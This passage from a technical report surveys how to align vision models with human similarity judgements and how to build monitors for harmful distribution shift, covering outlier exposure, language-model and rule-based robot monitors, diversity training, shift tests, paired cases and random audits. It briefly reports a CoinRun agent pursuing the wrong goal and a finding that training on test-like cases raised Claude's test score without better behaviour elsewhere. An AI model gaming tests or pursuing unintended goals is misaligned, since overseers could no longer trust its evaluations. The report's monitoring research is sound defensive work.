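Models can score above the last column because the test compares them with the majority's choice, and individuals often disagree with the majority. Most of the improvement was on coarse triplets, and the best model on fine triplets did not improve. Two general-purpose models that accept images, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.0% and 61.3% on coarse triplets without any such training, though Google has since released much newer models.

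AligNet also made the models' uncertainty about which of three pictures is the odd one out more like people's. The researchers used the time a person took to answer as a sign of doubt and compared it with the entropy of the model's similarities within the triplet. On coarse triplets, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before fine-tuning and between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards. A model could have human-like uncertainty on this task while its classifier still labels a white cat as a dog with high confidence.

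The fine-tuning moved pictures of the same kind of thing closer together and pushed unrelated kinds apart. In one ordinary network, pictures of lizards lay near those of some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After fine-tuning, they lay near pictures of other animals. This should help a detector notice a lizard among fruit, but it could make differences between two animals of the same kind harder to detect when those differences matter.

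### Effects on robustness and detection

Alignment made the models moderately more accurate under distribution shift. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each model's representations and tested them on six variations of the ImageNet test set. Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points on average. The largest average gain, 5.6 points, was on natural photographs that other networks tend to misclassify, and one model gained 9.5 points there. Average gains were smaller on corrupted photographs (1.8 points) and on drawings and sculptures of familiar objects (1.4 points).

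All the models also improved on BREEDS, a set of tests in which a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then be tested on poodles. But stronger models gained less. The image-and-text model SigLIP got slightly worse on corrupted photographs and artistic renditions, and its successor, SigLIP 2, barely changed or got worse on the ImageNet variations.

These tests measured accuracy, not whether a detector would raise an alarm. An earlier paper, *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023), did test detection. The researchers treated one class of images as normal and all others as foreign, and scored each new image by its similarity to the five nearest normal ones. They then repeated the test after applying a linear transformation learned from THINGS.

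| Image-and-text model | Average AUROC before | Average AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.897 | 0.915 |
| CLIP ViT-L, original data | 0.902 | 0.952 |
| CLIP ViT-L, two billion web images | 0.948 | 0.967 |

For the second model, the share of pairs in the wrong order fell by about half. The gain was largest when the normal class was a broad category and the test images showed members that were new to the detector. In one such test, the AUROC rose from 0.737 to 0.871. Alignment can reduce false alarms by making the detector accept new members of a category that need no special treatment, but it could also make the detector accept new members that do.

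Networks trained only on ImageNet did not improve. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues suspect that these networks lack some of the concepts people use to organise objects, whereas the image-and-text models have the concepts but weight them wrongly, which a linear transformation can correct.

How the transformation was fitted also mattered. When the researchers optimised only for agreement with people, 12.2% of images kept their nearest neighbour, and one model's accuracy on new classes, learned from five examples each, fell from 67.7% to 47.6%. They therefore added a penalty for changing the similarities between neighbouring images, after which 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbour and accuracy rose to 69.9%.

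### A high score from eight classes

Experiments by Mehta and Bonner suggest that a model can agree with people without learning everything they can distinguish, so a high similarity score may be weak evidence about what the model represents. They took the representations that an existing model, such as CLIP, had learned for all the ImageNet training photographs and found the directions along which these varied most. They split the photographs at the median along each of the first three directions, which gave 2³ = 8 broad classes. They then trained new networks from scratch to tell only these eight classes apart.

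Even a small network of an old design, trained this way, agreed with the THINGS judgements better than every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. It placed 82% of the objects more like people do than the same network trained on 1,000 classes. Networks trained with broad classes on about 1% of the photographs also did better than the 1,000-class network trained on all of them. Training on eight hand-defined classes, formed by combining natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, also gave better results than training on the 1,000 classes.

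Mehta and Bonner conclude that human-like representations can arise from very simple training objectives, but note that people also recognise far more categories than a few broad distinctions can provide. The result is a reason for caution in monitoring, because the network with the highest score was trained on eight classes, which does not directly teach it to distinguish two animals in the same class. RSA scores on THINGS evidently depend much more on getting the broad categories right than on making fine distinctions.

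### Rare distinctions

A calculation shows how little a rare distinction can affect the score. Suppose a test uses 1,000 objects, including ten edible mushrooms that each have a poisonous lookalike, and one feature is all that distinguishes each mushroom from its lookalike. The feature then separates 10 of the 499,500 pairs. Suppose a model lacks it and ranks these ten pairs as the most alike of all, while people, who know about the poison, rank them as the most different. If the model puts all the other pairs in the same order as people do, then

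ρ ≈ 1 − 60/499,500 ≈ 0.9999

Odd-one-out tests have the same weakness. About one random triplet in 16,650 contains a mushroom and its own lookalike. Even then, the third picture will nearly always show something unrelated, such as a chair, and both people and the model will pick it as the odd one out.

In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) found a good overall match between a model and people that concealed a poor match on one feature. They had models rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs among 360 photographs of rocks, used the ratings to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space, and rotated that space to match people's as closely as possible. GPT-4o's dimensions correlated with people's at 0.75 on average and at 0.93 for lightness, but only at 0.32 for hue, the difference between red and green. The correlations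 for hue were 0.09 for CLIP and 0.01 for ResNet-50, whose distances came directly from their representations rather than from ratings.

When Sanders and colleagues gave GPT-4o's space ten dimensions instead of eight, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80. The model's ratings had reflected hue, but eight dimensions were too few to represent it well. They also note that an overall correlation can understate agreement, because people and a model may use the same features but weight them differently. Checking features one at a time avoids both problems, but researchers must first know which features to check.

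### Context and importance

Distances between fixed points also leave out two properties of human similarity. As Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, recount, the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected the idea of similarity as distance in 1977 because people's judgements are asymmetric and depend on context. In a well-known example, people found North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. Tversky's own model compares sets of features:

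s(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

A and B are the features of a and b, f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Suppose f counts features, and North Korea and China share five, while North Korea has two of its own and China has six. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, North Korea's similarity to China is 3.4 and China's similarity to North Korea is 1.8. A distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot reproduce this difference.

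Born and colleagues built a model that takes context into account. In their data, people had seen a central picture surrounded by eight others and chosen the two most like it. The researchers turned these choices into triplets, with the central picture c as context, and computed similarity as

S_ij|c = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

A small network computes the matrix A_c from the context picture, so the context determines how much each feature counts. In one triplet of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, a model without context picked the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. When the context was a deer, people picked the canoe, and so did the new model. Adding context improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15%, even helping models already fine-tuned with AligNet. Similarity in the new model is still symmetric, though, and its only context is one picture.

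A detector also has to suit the context in which it is used. An animal shelter that sorts by species and a breeder who selects by coat colour would want different distances between the same photographs.

Two things can also look similar when the difference between them is morally important. A toy pistol may look almost the same as a real one, and someone picking the odd one out of three pictures has little reason to dwell on the difference. A distance learned from such judgements would place the two pistols close together, although a guard who mistook one for the other could kill somebody.

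Researchers can compare a model's representations with people's judgements of importance. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) does this with ratings of moral intensity. Its training method, ReSO, lowered an eight-billion-parameter model's score on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 26.2 to 14.7, where lower is better. A control with shuffled human data lowered the score only to 23.8, so most of the gain seems to depend on the content of that data. The model's score on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that a model should not refuse, fell from 87.3 to 82.7. Both tests measure behaviour, so they do not establish that a detector using the new representations would flag morally important changes.

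### When the wrong model fits best

Many comparisons first transform a model's representations to fit human choices and then test the transformed representations on new pictures. A good result may reflect the flexibility of the transformation more than any likeness between the model and people. For example, a full transformation matrix for a representation of 768 numbers has 589,824 adjustable entries.

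Avitan and Golan tested whether such comparisons identify the right model when the right answer is known. They fitted 20 vision models to the THINGS judgements and adjusted the randomness of each model's choices to match the disagreement among people. They then used one model at a time to generate artificial "human" choices and fitted all 20 models to these choices from scratch. Finally, they checked which model best predicted new choices, which should have been the one that generated the data.

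With a few thousand triplets, the model that had generated the data ranked first less than 20% of the time, and with 100,000, less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million triplets, nearly as many as THINGS contains, it ranked first less than 80% of the time. The mistakes were systematic, and one version of CLIP often ranked first on data that other models had generated. Less flexible fitting identified the right model more often but predicted people's choices less well.

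Comparing models with real people is even harder, because none of the candidate models exactly matches the human mind. Avitan and Golan recommend testing with pictures on which the models disagree or that fall outside the training distribution. A white cat would meet both conditions in a comparison of a colour rule and a shape rule.

### Whether large models come to share human concepts

A hopeful answer to most of these limits is that models trained on enough varied data should arrive at much the same concepts as people, because both have to represent the same world. If so, large models will lack few of the features that people care about, and a modest amount of human feedback will be enough to give the features they have their proper weight.

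*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) surveys evidence that separately trained systems arrange things in similar ways. In one study, researchers matched images to words using only the distances within each set, without any example pairs. They matched up to 100% correctly in a small test with ten classes, and a classifier built on the same principle labelled 51.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

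The experiments with rocks and with THINGS also support the hopeful view. Sanders and colleagues predicted how people would classify rocks better from the similarity spaces of GPT-4o and Llama 4 than from people's own similarity ratings. This may be because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, which makes the human space noisy. In the 2023 study by Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, judgements about 1,854 pictures were enough to reorganise models that had learned from hundreds of millions of pictures, which suggests that the concepts were already in the models.

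Other evidence suggests that size alone will not make models more human-like. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 open language models, each on 35,000 questions about the similarity of 128 objects. The number of parameters, which ranged from 100 million to 42 billion, had little effect on agreement with people, but training to follow instructions had a large effect. Developers already give nearly all widely used models such training. Among the ImageNet transformers that AligNet improved, the largest was initially less human-like than the smallest.

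In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) asked 115 people which of two pairs of words or pictures was more alike. The answers agreed only partly with those of 12 widely used embedding models, which turn words or pictures into representations for search. Many of these models are small or several years old, and people also disagree with each other, so this is weaker evidence against convergence in the largest models. Metamers and the errors that remain even with DINOv2's features are more direct signs of missing distinctions.

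Ramidi and Scharp doubt that convergence shows models approaching a fundamental description of reality. The shared structure might come from the methods for building representations, from the way human brains work, or from conditions on Earth. A human origin would be good news for monitoring, because the models would have picked up human concepts. But it would be less reassuring in situations unlike any that people have described, where models have less human data to learn from.

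The evidence for convergence is strongest for broad categories, which also dominate the scores. A model that lacks only a few features can still fail often. The colour classifier lacks one feature and mislabels every white cat. A detector also may not use the concepts that a model has, as the test of vision-language models on mislabelled ImageNet photographs showed.

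## Monitors built to notice what people care about

A detector cannot learn from ordinary data alone which changes matter to people, even if it uses a more complete model of those data, such as a generative model. A generative model learns the probability density p(x) of its training data, which is high where examples are close together and low where they are sparse, so a detector can flag inputs with low density. The model is also trained to represent the whole picture, including an animal's shape, whereas a classifier can rely on colour alone.

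### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose a warehouse handles cubic crates whose sides are equally likely to be any length up to 1 metre. If the computer records side lengths, every crate has the same probability density and none looks unusual. If it records volumes, large crates have the lowest density, so a detector set to flag the 5% with the lowest density flags the largest crates. If it records how many crates fit along a metre, the same detector flags the smallest 5%. All three records contain the same information about the same crates.

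Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the problem is general. If an invertible function f turns x into new coordinates, the density becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. With a suitable f, one can give every input the same density or reverse the ranking of normal and unusual inputs, even if the density model is perfect. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) illustrates the effect on several popular anomaly detectors. Real generative models can also rank images badly. Some that trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave house numbers a higher density than those photographs, as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich observed in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018).

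Li and colleagues point out that detecting a shift requires a ratio of two densities:

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is foreign are a constant times the ratio of p(x | OOD), the density of foreign inputs, to the density of ordinary inputs. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But ordinary data contain no information about p(x | OOD).

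In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, inputs are normally distributed with variance 1, with mean 0 for ordinary inputs and mean 2 for foreign ones. The detector uses a normal density with mean μ and the same variance, so it ranks inputs by their distance from μ. The table gives the resulting AUROC for this case and for foreign inputs with mean −2.

| Mean of the detector's density | Foreign inputs around 2 | Foreign inputs around −2 |
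|---|---|---|
| 0 (the true density) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| −100 | 0.921 | 0.079 |

A density centred on −100 describes the ordinary inputs very poorly, but it ranks larger numbers as more unusual. That is the best rule if the foreign inputs are larger and the worst if they are smaller, so an engineer has to know which way the data will shift.

The same happened with real features. When Li and colleagues deliberately made the density model behind Mahalanobis distance fit ImageNet worse, its detection of new objects steadily improved. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) supports this finding but also warns that benchmarks can exaggerate failures. In one benchmark, the supposedly foreign images included a class from the training data, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

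The right level of detail also depends on the user. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If the two species are equally common, a model that learns the frequency of each breed rates a typical dog as 100 times less probable than a typical cat. A model that learns only whether an animal is a cat or a dog would be better for detecting other species, but would miss a new breed. Someone therefore has to specify, in some form, which differences the monitor should detect.

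### Outlier exposure

One way to do this is to show the network examples of foreign inputs during training. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced, the network learns to classify ordinary inputs and to be undecided about outliers. The loss is

L = average over ordinary (x, y) of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · average over outliers x′ of [−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)]

K is the number of classes and λ sets the weight of the outliers. With two classes, the outlier term is 2.02 when the network assigns one class a probability of 98.2%, and it falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the network assigns each class 50%.

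Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained image classifiers this way, using large collections of assorted photographs as outliers and different collections for testing. The detector used the classifier's highest class probability. The table shows false alarms at a threshold that catches 95% of foreign images, which is the reverse of this report's usual convention.

| Ordinary data | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
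|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 other classes) | 0.731 | 0.879 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.649 | 0.922 | 66.3% | 14.0% |

Training a model on outliers can also help it detect things quite unlike them. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers could also detect emojis as outliers. Outliers made by adding noise did not work, because the network quickly memorised the noise pattern.

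Li and colleagues found narrower benefits in a variant that adds an extra class for "anything else". They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. *AP-OOD* (2026) likewise warns that a network may learn the wrong boundary if the outliers used in training differ from those encountered in use.

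Outlier exposure can also make the network worse at its main task. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with it, detection of new classes mostly improved, but accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures, and fell by over 10% on familiar classes in altered or differently sourced pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ to keep the effect on ordinary accuracy negligible and fine-tuned existing networks for most of their tests, which may explain part of the difference.

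Some of the lost confidence may be appropriate. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a model should not try to handle every change in appearance, because some artefacts make the input unusable and the model's answer unreliable. An operator would want the model to be confident about a slightly blurred cat but not about one hidden behind a printed label.

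Outlier exposure changes the network's training, so it can add a missing feature to the representation as well as make the score use one that is already there. It suits new classes better than white cats, because developers who have photographs of white cats can label them "cat" and train the network to classify them correctly rather than with low confidence.

### A monitor with its own representation

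If the task model represents a white cat and a white dog with the same numbers, no score computed from those numbers can separate them. A model with much broader training may represent them differently, so developers can compute the alarm from that model and leave the task model unchanged.

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built such a monitor for drones and vehicles. They describe an aircraft that is confident of its landing position, and rightly so, but the building it is about to land on is on fire. The monitor works in three steps:

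1. Software describes the scene in words, and a small language model turns the description into a vector.
2. The monitor compares this vector with stored vectors from ordinary operation. In the simplest version, the score is minus the cosine similarity to the closest one.
3. If the score exceeds the 95th percentile of ordinary scores, a larger language model decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and which escape plan to use.

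When the stored scenes were varied enough, the small model recognised anomalies more accurately than GPT-4, a leading model at the time. Variety mattered more than the number of scenes. The larger model then had to separate the dangerous anomalies from the harmless ones. In tests with an air taxi, GPT-4 ordered an escape for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

Computing a vector took 0.028 seconds on the drone's computer, but a reasoned answer from GPT-4 took about 19 seconds. Sinha and colleagues therefore had the flight planner keep several escape routes open while the larger model worked. In 500 simulated emergencies, with a delay of up to 1.5 seconds, the drone always reached the chosen landing area. When it started planning an escape only after the decision, it reached the area in just 15% of cases.

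The monitor can still fail if the description leaves out the decisive fact, or if the monitor represents an ordinary scene and an anomalous one too similarly. For example, the descriptions of a flying bird and a swarming flock are similar, but only the flock is unusual for the air taxi. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) compares image representations directly instead of using descriptions, which also lets it locate the anomaly in the picture.

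Aligning the monitor's representation with human judgements of similarity may help. This alignment improved image-and-text models' detection of new classes in the 2023 tests described earlier. Muttenthaler and colleagues' later models also learned better from one labelled example per class in 32 of 40 comparisons. That could help an operator who has found just one example of a dangerous object, though the study did not test the models as monitors.

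### Monitors with written rules

Developers can also tell a monitor in words what matters. In an early example, *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) used a language model to identify objects in a scene that might confuse a robot. The model's conclusions generally agreed with human reasoning.

*OLED* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the monitor explicit rules. Each rule specifies when it applies, what counts as a violation, and which exceptions are acceptable. The rule about dropping things applies while the robot carries an object. The robot violates it if the object falls before a proper release, but may set the object down on an intermediate support. A pen lying on a table is therefore normal before the robot picks it up, but a fault after it slips from the gripper. The two cases may look the same in a single image, so the monitor uses earlier frames to tell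 them apart.

A language model adapts the rules to each new task, and a separate vision model estimates the probability that a rule applies and that the robot has broken it. The monitor needs only camera images and the task description, not the robot's internal activations. Across four datasets, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failed and successful runs) was 3.1 to 10.3 percentage points higher than that of a vision-language model built for detecting robot failures. The monitor was less accurate at identifying when a problem began. On one dataset, it came within 25 video frames of the start in 38.75% of cases, compared with 23.75% for the other model.

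A robot or game agent may pursue the wrong goal without any sign of uncertainty. *Sentinel*, a monitor described in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), therefore combines two checks. One compares the robot's successive action plans and raises an alarm when they are inconsistent. The other uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the task is progressing. The CoinRun agent would probably pass the consistency check because it keeps running to the right, but the progress check could detect that it had left the coin behind.

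In one set of tests, the consistency check caught 99% of erratic failures, and the two checks together caught every failure, with false alarms in 13% of successful runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that Sentinel detected over 97% of unknown failures across simulated and real robots. Results depend on the vision-language model and how it is prompted. One combination flagged every run as a failure, which made it useless as a monitor.

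Written rules can also help when the decisive fact is not in the input, such as a change in the law or a guideline, but only if someone updates the monitor's rules to reflect it.

### Models trained to disagree

Independently trained networks tend to learn the same shortcut, so an ensemble may agree on a wrong answer. DivDis and D-BAT, two methods from 2022, train models to agree on the labelled training data and disagree on unlabelled deployment data. If every training cat is black and every training dog is white, models can fit the labels using either colour or shape, but they must use different rules to disagree on the deployment data.

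D-BAT trains the models one after another. With two classes, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of "dog" from the existing model and the new one. The new model minimises its ordinary loss on the training data plus a weighted average, over the unlabelled data, of

−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

The term in square brackets is the probability that the two models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its predicted probabilities. Suppose the first model gives a white cat a 98.2% probability of being a dog. The penalty is 3.34 if the new model does the same and 0.04 if it gives "cat" 98.2%. This rewards the new model for using shape without requiring any labelled white cats.

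DivDis trains several output layers on a shared network and penalises the mutual information between their answers on the unlabelled data. This pushes the answers to be independent rather than opposite, which matters for the animal shelter. The table compares a colour rule with a shape rule.

| Animals in the unlabelled data | Share on which the rules disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
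| Black cats and white dogs | 0% | 0.69 |
| All four kinds, equally common | 50% | 0 |
| White cats and black dogs | 100% | 0.69 |

D-BAT's training objective favours the shape rule most strongly when the shelter has only white cats and black dogs. In that shelter, DivDis would penalise the pairing of the colour and shape rules as heavily as two copies of the colour rule, since each rule's answer determines the other's. DivDis works best when the shelter has a mixture of black cats, white cats, black dogs and white dogs.

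Once the models disagree, a person has to choose between them. One labelled white cat is enough to show whether the label depends on colour or shape. Armstrong's approach, concept extrapolation, works the same way. In the CoinRun replication, a person chose between two candidate goals.

Models can disagree without differing in a way that matters. If every animal in the shelter stands on a tiled floor, a new model could learn to classify by colour except on tiles, where it gives the opposite answer. It would fit the training data perfectly and disagree with the first model on every shelter animal, without representing shape. A flexible model may also disagree about harmless inputs, so the operator needs to know how much disagreement is normal.

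These methods can supply a feature the original model never learned. But they need unlabelled examples in which the old pattern does not hold, which developers may not have before deployment, and they need more training whenever the data change. If the labels change but the inputs do not, the unlabelled data contain nothing new for the models to disagree about.

### Tests for harmful shift

Some monitors measure how easily a model's predictions can be made to contradict each other, and compare the result with the same measurement on ordinary data. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) applies this method to two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL. These models take a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training.

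Their monitor, CALD, temporarily fine-tunes the final part of the model on two sets of rows. One is a labelled anchor set of ordinary rows, on which the model should stay accurate. The other is an unlabelled batch of 128 new rows, on which it should move away from its own original answers. The loss is

L = L_anchor + β · L_batch

L_anchor is the usual cross-entropy. L_batch is low when the model gives more probability to answers it did not originally choose. If the new rows are ordinary, changing the model's answers on them makes it harder to stay accurate on the anchor, so L_anchor remains high. If the rows are unfamiliar, changing the answers interferes less with accuracy on the anchor, and L_anchor falls further.

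The researchers first repeat this 50 times with ordinary batches. The monitor then raises an alarm if a new batch gives a lower anchor loss than 95% of them. Calibration takes 2,500 fine-tuning steps and each new batch takes 50. If nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm is at most

0.05 + 1/(50 + 1) ≈ 0.07

Nguyen and colleagues tested 14 shifts. They called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points and benign otherwise, which gave seven of each. The table shows the average results for each group, with every monitor set to a 5% false alarm rate on unshifted data.

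| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Maximum probability | 95% | 45% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 61% |
| Comparison of whole distributions (MMD) | 94% | 17% |

The better version of CALD has a better balance than most alternatives. It also beats plain maximum probability, but the two are about equal without one benign dataset, on which accuracy rose after the shift. The researchers chose CALD's learning rate separately for each case, using known shifted data, but report that a fixed rate worked about as well on average.

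The simple score works here, despite its failures on single inputs, because a batch averages out much of the ordinary variation. In the earlier example with 500 irrelevant features, a white cat's Mahalanobis score was only about 0.6 of a standard deviation above normal. The mean score of 128 white cats would be more than six standard errors above normal, which is easy to detect. If only one animal in 20 is a white cat, the difference shrinks to 0.3 of a standard error. A batch of any size looks normal if the representation does not reflect the shift.

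CALD's theoretical guarantee that the anchor loss separates ordinary from shifted data holds only for extreme shifts. Nguyen and colleagues checked ten benchmarks and found that none met the guarantee's condition, although the mechanism the theory describes was present in nine. They also explain that no monitor based only on features can perfectly distinguish harmful from benign shifts, because harm depends on whether more inputs fall where the model makes mistakes, and the monitor also responds to changes elsewhere. They exclude changes in the labelling rule from the method's scope.

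*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that tracks how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. It computes Shapley values, which give each feature a share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, and then trains a classifier to distinguish the values for new data from those for ordinary data. The monitor raises an alarm only if the classifier does better than chance.

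Monitoring a model's Shapley values can expose a change that separate checks of each feature miss. In one experiment, a model predicted the product of two features, and the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.2. Each feature's own distribution stayed the same, so standard tests on the features found no significant difference (p = 0.33 and 0.60). The same tests on the Shapley values did, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

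A feature that the model does not use has a Shapley value of zero. Mougan and colleagues consider this an advantage because changes in that feature cause no false alarms. It is a drawback for the colour classifier, because shape always has a value of zero and a shelter with white cats and black dogs therefore gives exactly the same explanations as the training data. A test for harmful shift can thus miss changes in a feature that the model should have used.

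### Paired cases

Testers who suspect which facts matter can check them directly before deployment by writing two versions of a case that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether the parents have consented to a blood transfusion. The same idea works with pictures, as when Penzel and Denzler changed only the colour of an animal's fur.

A useful test set also needs control pairs, in which the change should not affect the answer, such as a change to the hospital's name instead of the parents' decision. To pass both the control pairs and the decisive ones, a model must distinguish the two kinds of change. With only one kind of pair, a model that ignores every edit would pass all the controls, or one that reacts to every edit might pass many of the decisive pairs.

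Testers can compute the uncertainty score s on the same pairs. For a decisive change from x to x′, they record whether the answer changes correctly and how much the score rises, s(x′) − s(x). If the answer stays the same and the score rises no more than it does for control pairs, they have found a silent failure. Because everything else in the pair is constant, they won't mistake a high score on a difficult case for sensitivity to the change.

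Pairs can also help identify the cause. If the model gives the wrong answer but can state the changed fact when prompted, it represents the fact but makes too little use of it. If a trained probe cannot recover the fact from any layer, the model may not represent it. When the decisive fact is outside the input, testers cannot write a pair, because both versions would be identical. They have to add the missing date or consent record and check whether the model uses it.

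The method raises no alarms in deployment, but it takes expert time and may test the wrong facts. The experiments with Claude showed that training on cases like those in a test can improve the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere, so developers also need to keep the pairs out of training and vary their style.

### Random audits

People can also check a random sample of the system's ordinary decisions, which doesn't require guessing which feature will matter. This can find failures with any of the three causes if the reviewers have the facts they need. For example, a reviewer checking a decision about a hospital scan would need the consent records as well as the scan to discover that the patient has withdrawn consent.

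If a fault occurs in a share q of uses, the probability that a sample of n uses contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

To make this at least 95%, n must be at least log 0.05 / log(1 − q).

| How often the fault occurs | Uses to check for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These numbers hold only if reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise 80%, they need 373 checks for a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs in 1% of uses. A clean sample of 299 is evidence, at 95% confidence, that the fault rate is below 1%, as long as future use resembles the period of the sample. The system may still have faults. The same formula applies to paired cases. If a model passes 68 randomly chosen pairs, testers can rule out failure rates above 4.3% at the same confidence for pairs of that kind, but not for kinds they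 never thought to write.

At five minutes per case, 299 checks take about 25 hours. If reviewers check one use in 100, the sample takes 29,900 uses to complete, and a fault with a 1% rate will have occurred about 299 times by then. That many errors may be acceptable for mislabelled fruit but not for drug overdoses. Audits are therefore weakest for rare faults with severe consequences, which developers need to prevent or catch by checking each action before it happens.

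A detector can select some doubtful cases for reviewers, but part of the sample should stay random. Reviewers who see only flagged cases could miss confident errors, which may get more normal scores than hard questions that the model answers correctly.

### What each approach requires

| Approach | What developers need in advance | False alarms | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | Outliers that resemble those in deployment | Lower in tests on new classes; may rise for harmless changes in appearance | Retraining, and possibly lower accuracy |
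| Separate monitor | Ordinary examples, a task description or written rules | About 5% by design for the small model in Sinha and colleagues' monitor; 13% for Sentinel in one set of tests | A second model running during use |
| Models trained to disagree | Unlabelled inputs that break the old pattern | Depend on whether the models disagree about relevant features | More training, and a few labels |
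| Harmful-shift test | Labelled ordinary data and batches of new inputs | At most about 7% per batch for CALD without a shift; often far more after benign shifts | Calibration and repeated fine-tuning |
| Paired cases | The facts that should change the answer | None during use | Expert time to write and check cases |
| Random audits | A standard for judging the answers | No automatic alarms, but most checks find nothing wrong | Continuing human review, and delay |

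Combining monitors can cover more causes, but it also produces more false alarms. If two monitors each flag 5% of ordinary inputs independently, together they flag 9.75%, or 975 unnecessary reviews for every 10,000 ordinary photographs a system handles in a day. A second monitor also helps less when it misses the same inputs as the first. Two networks that classify by colour would both accept the white cat. Replacing one of them with a reviewer who sees a random 3% of the photographs would catch about three white cats in every 100.
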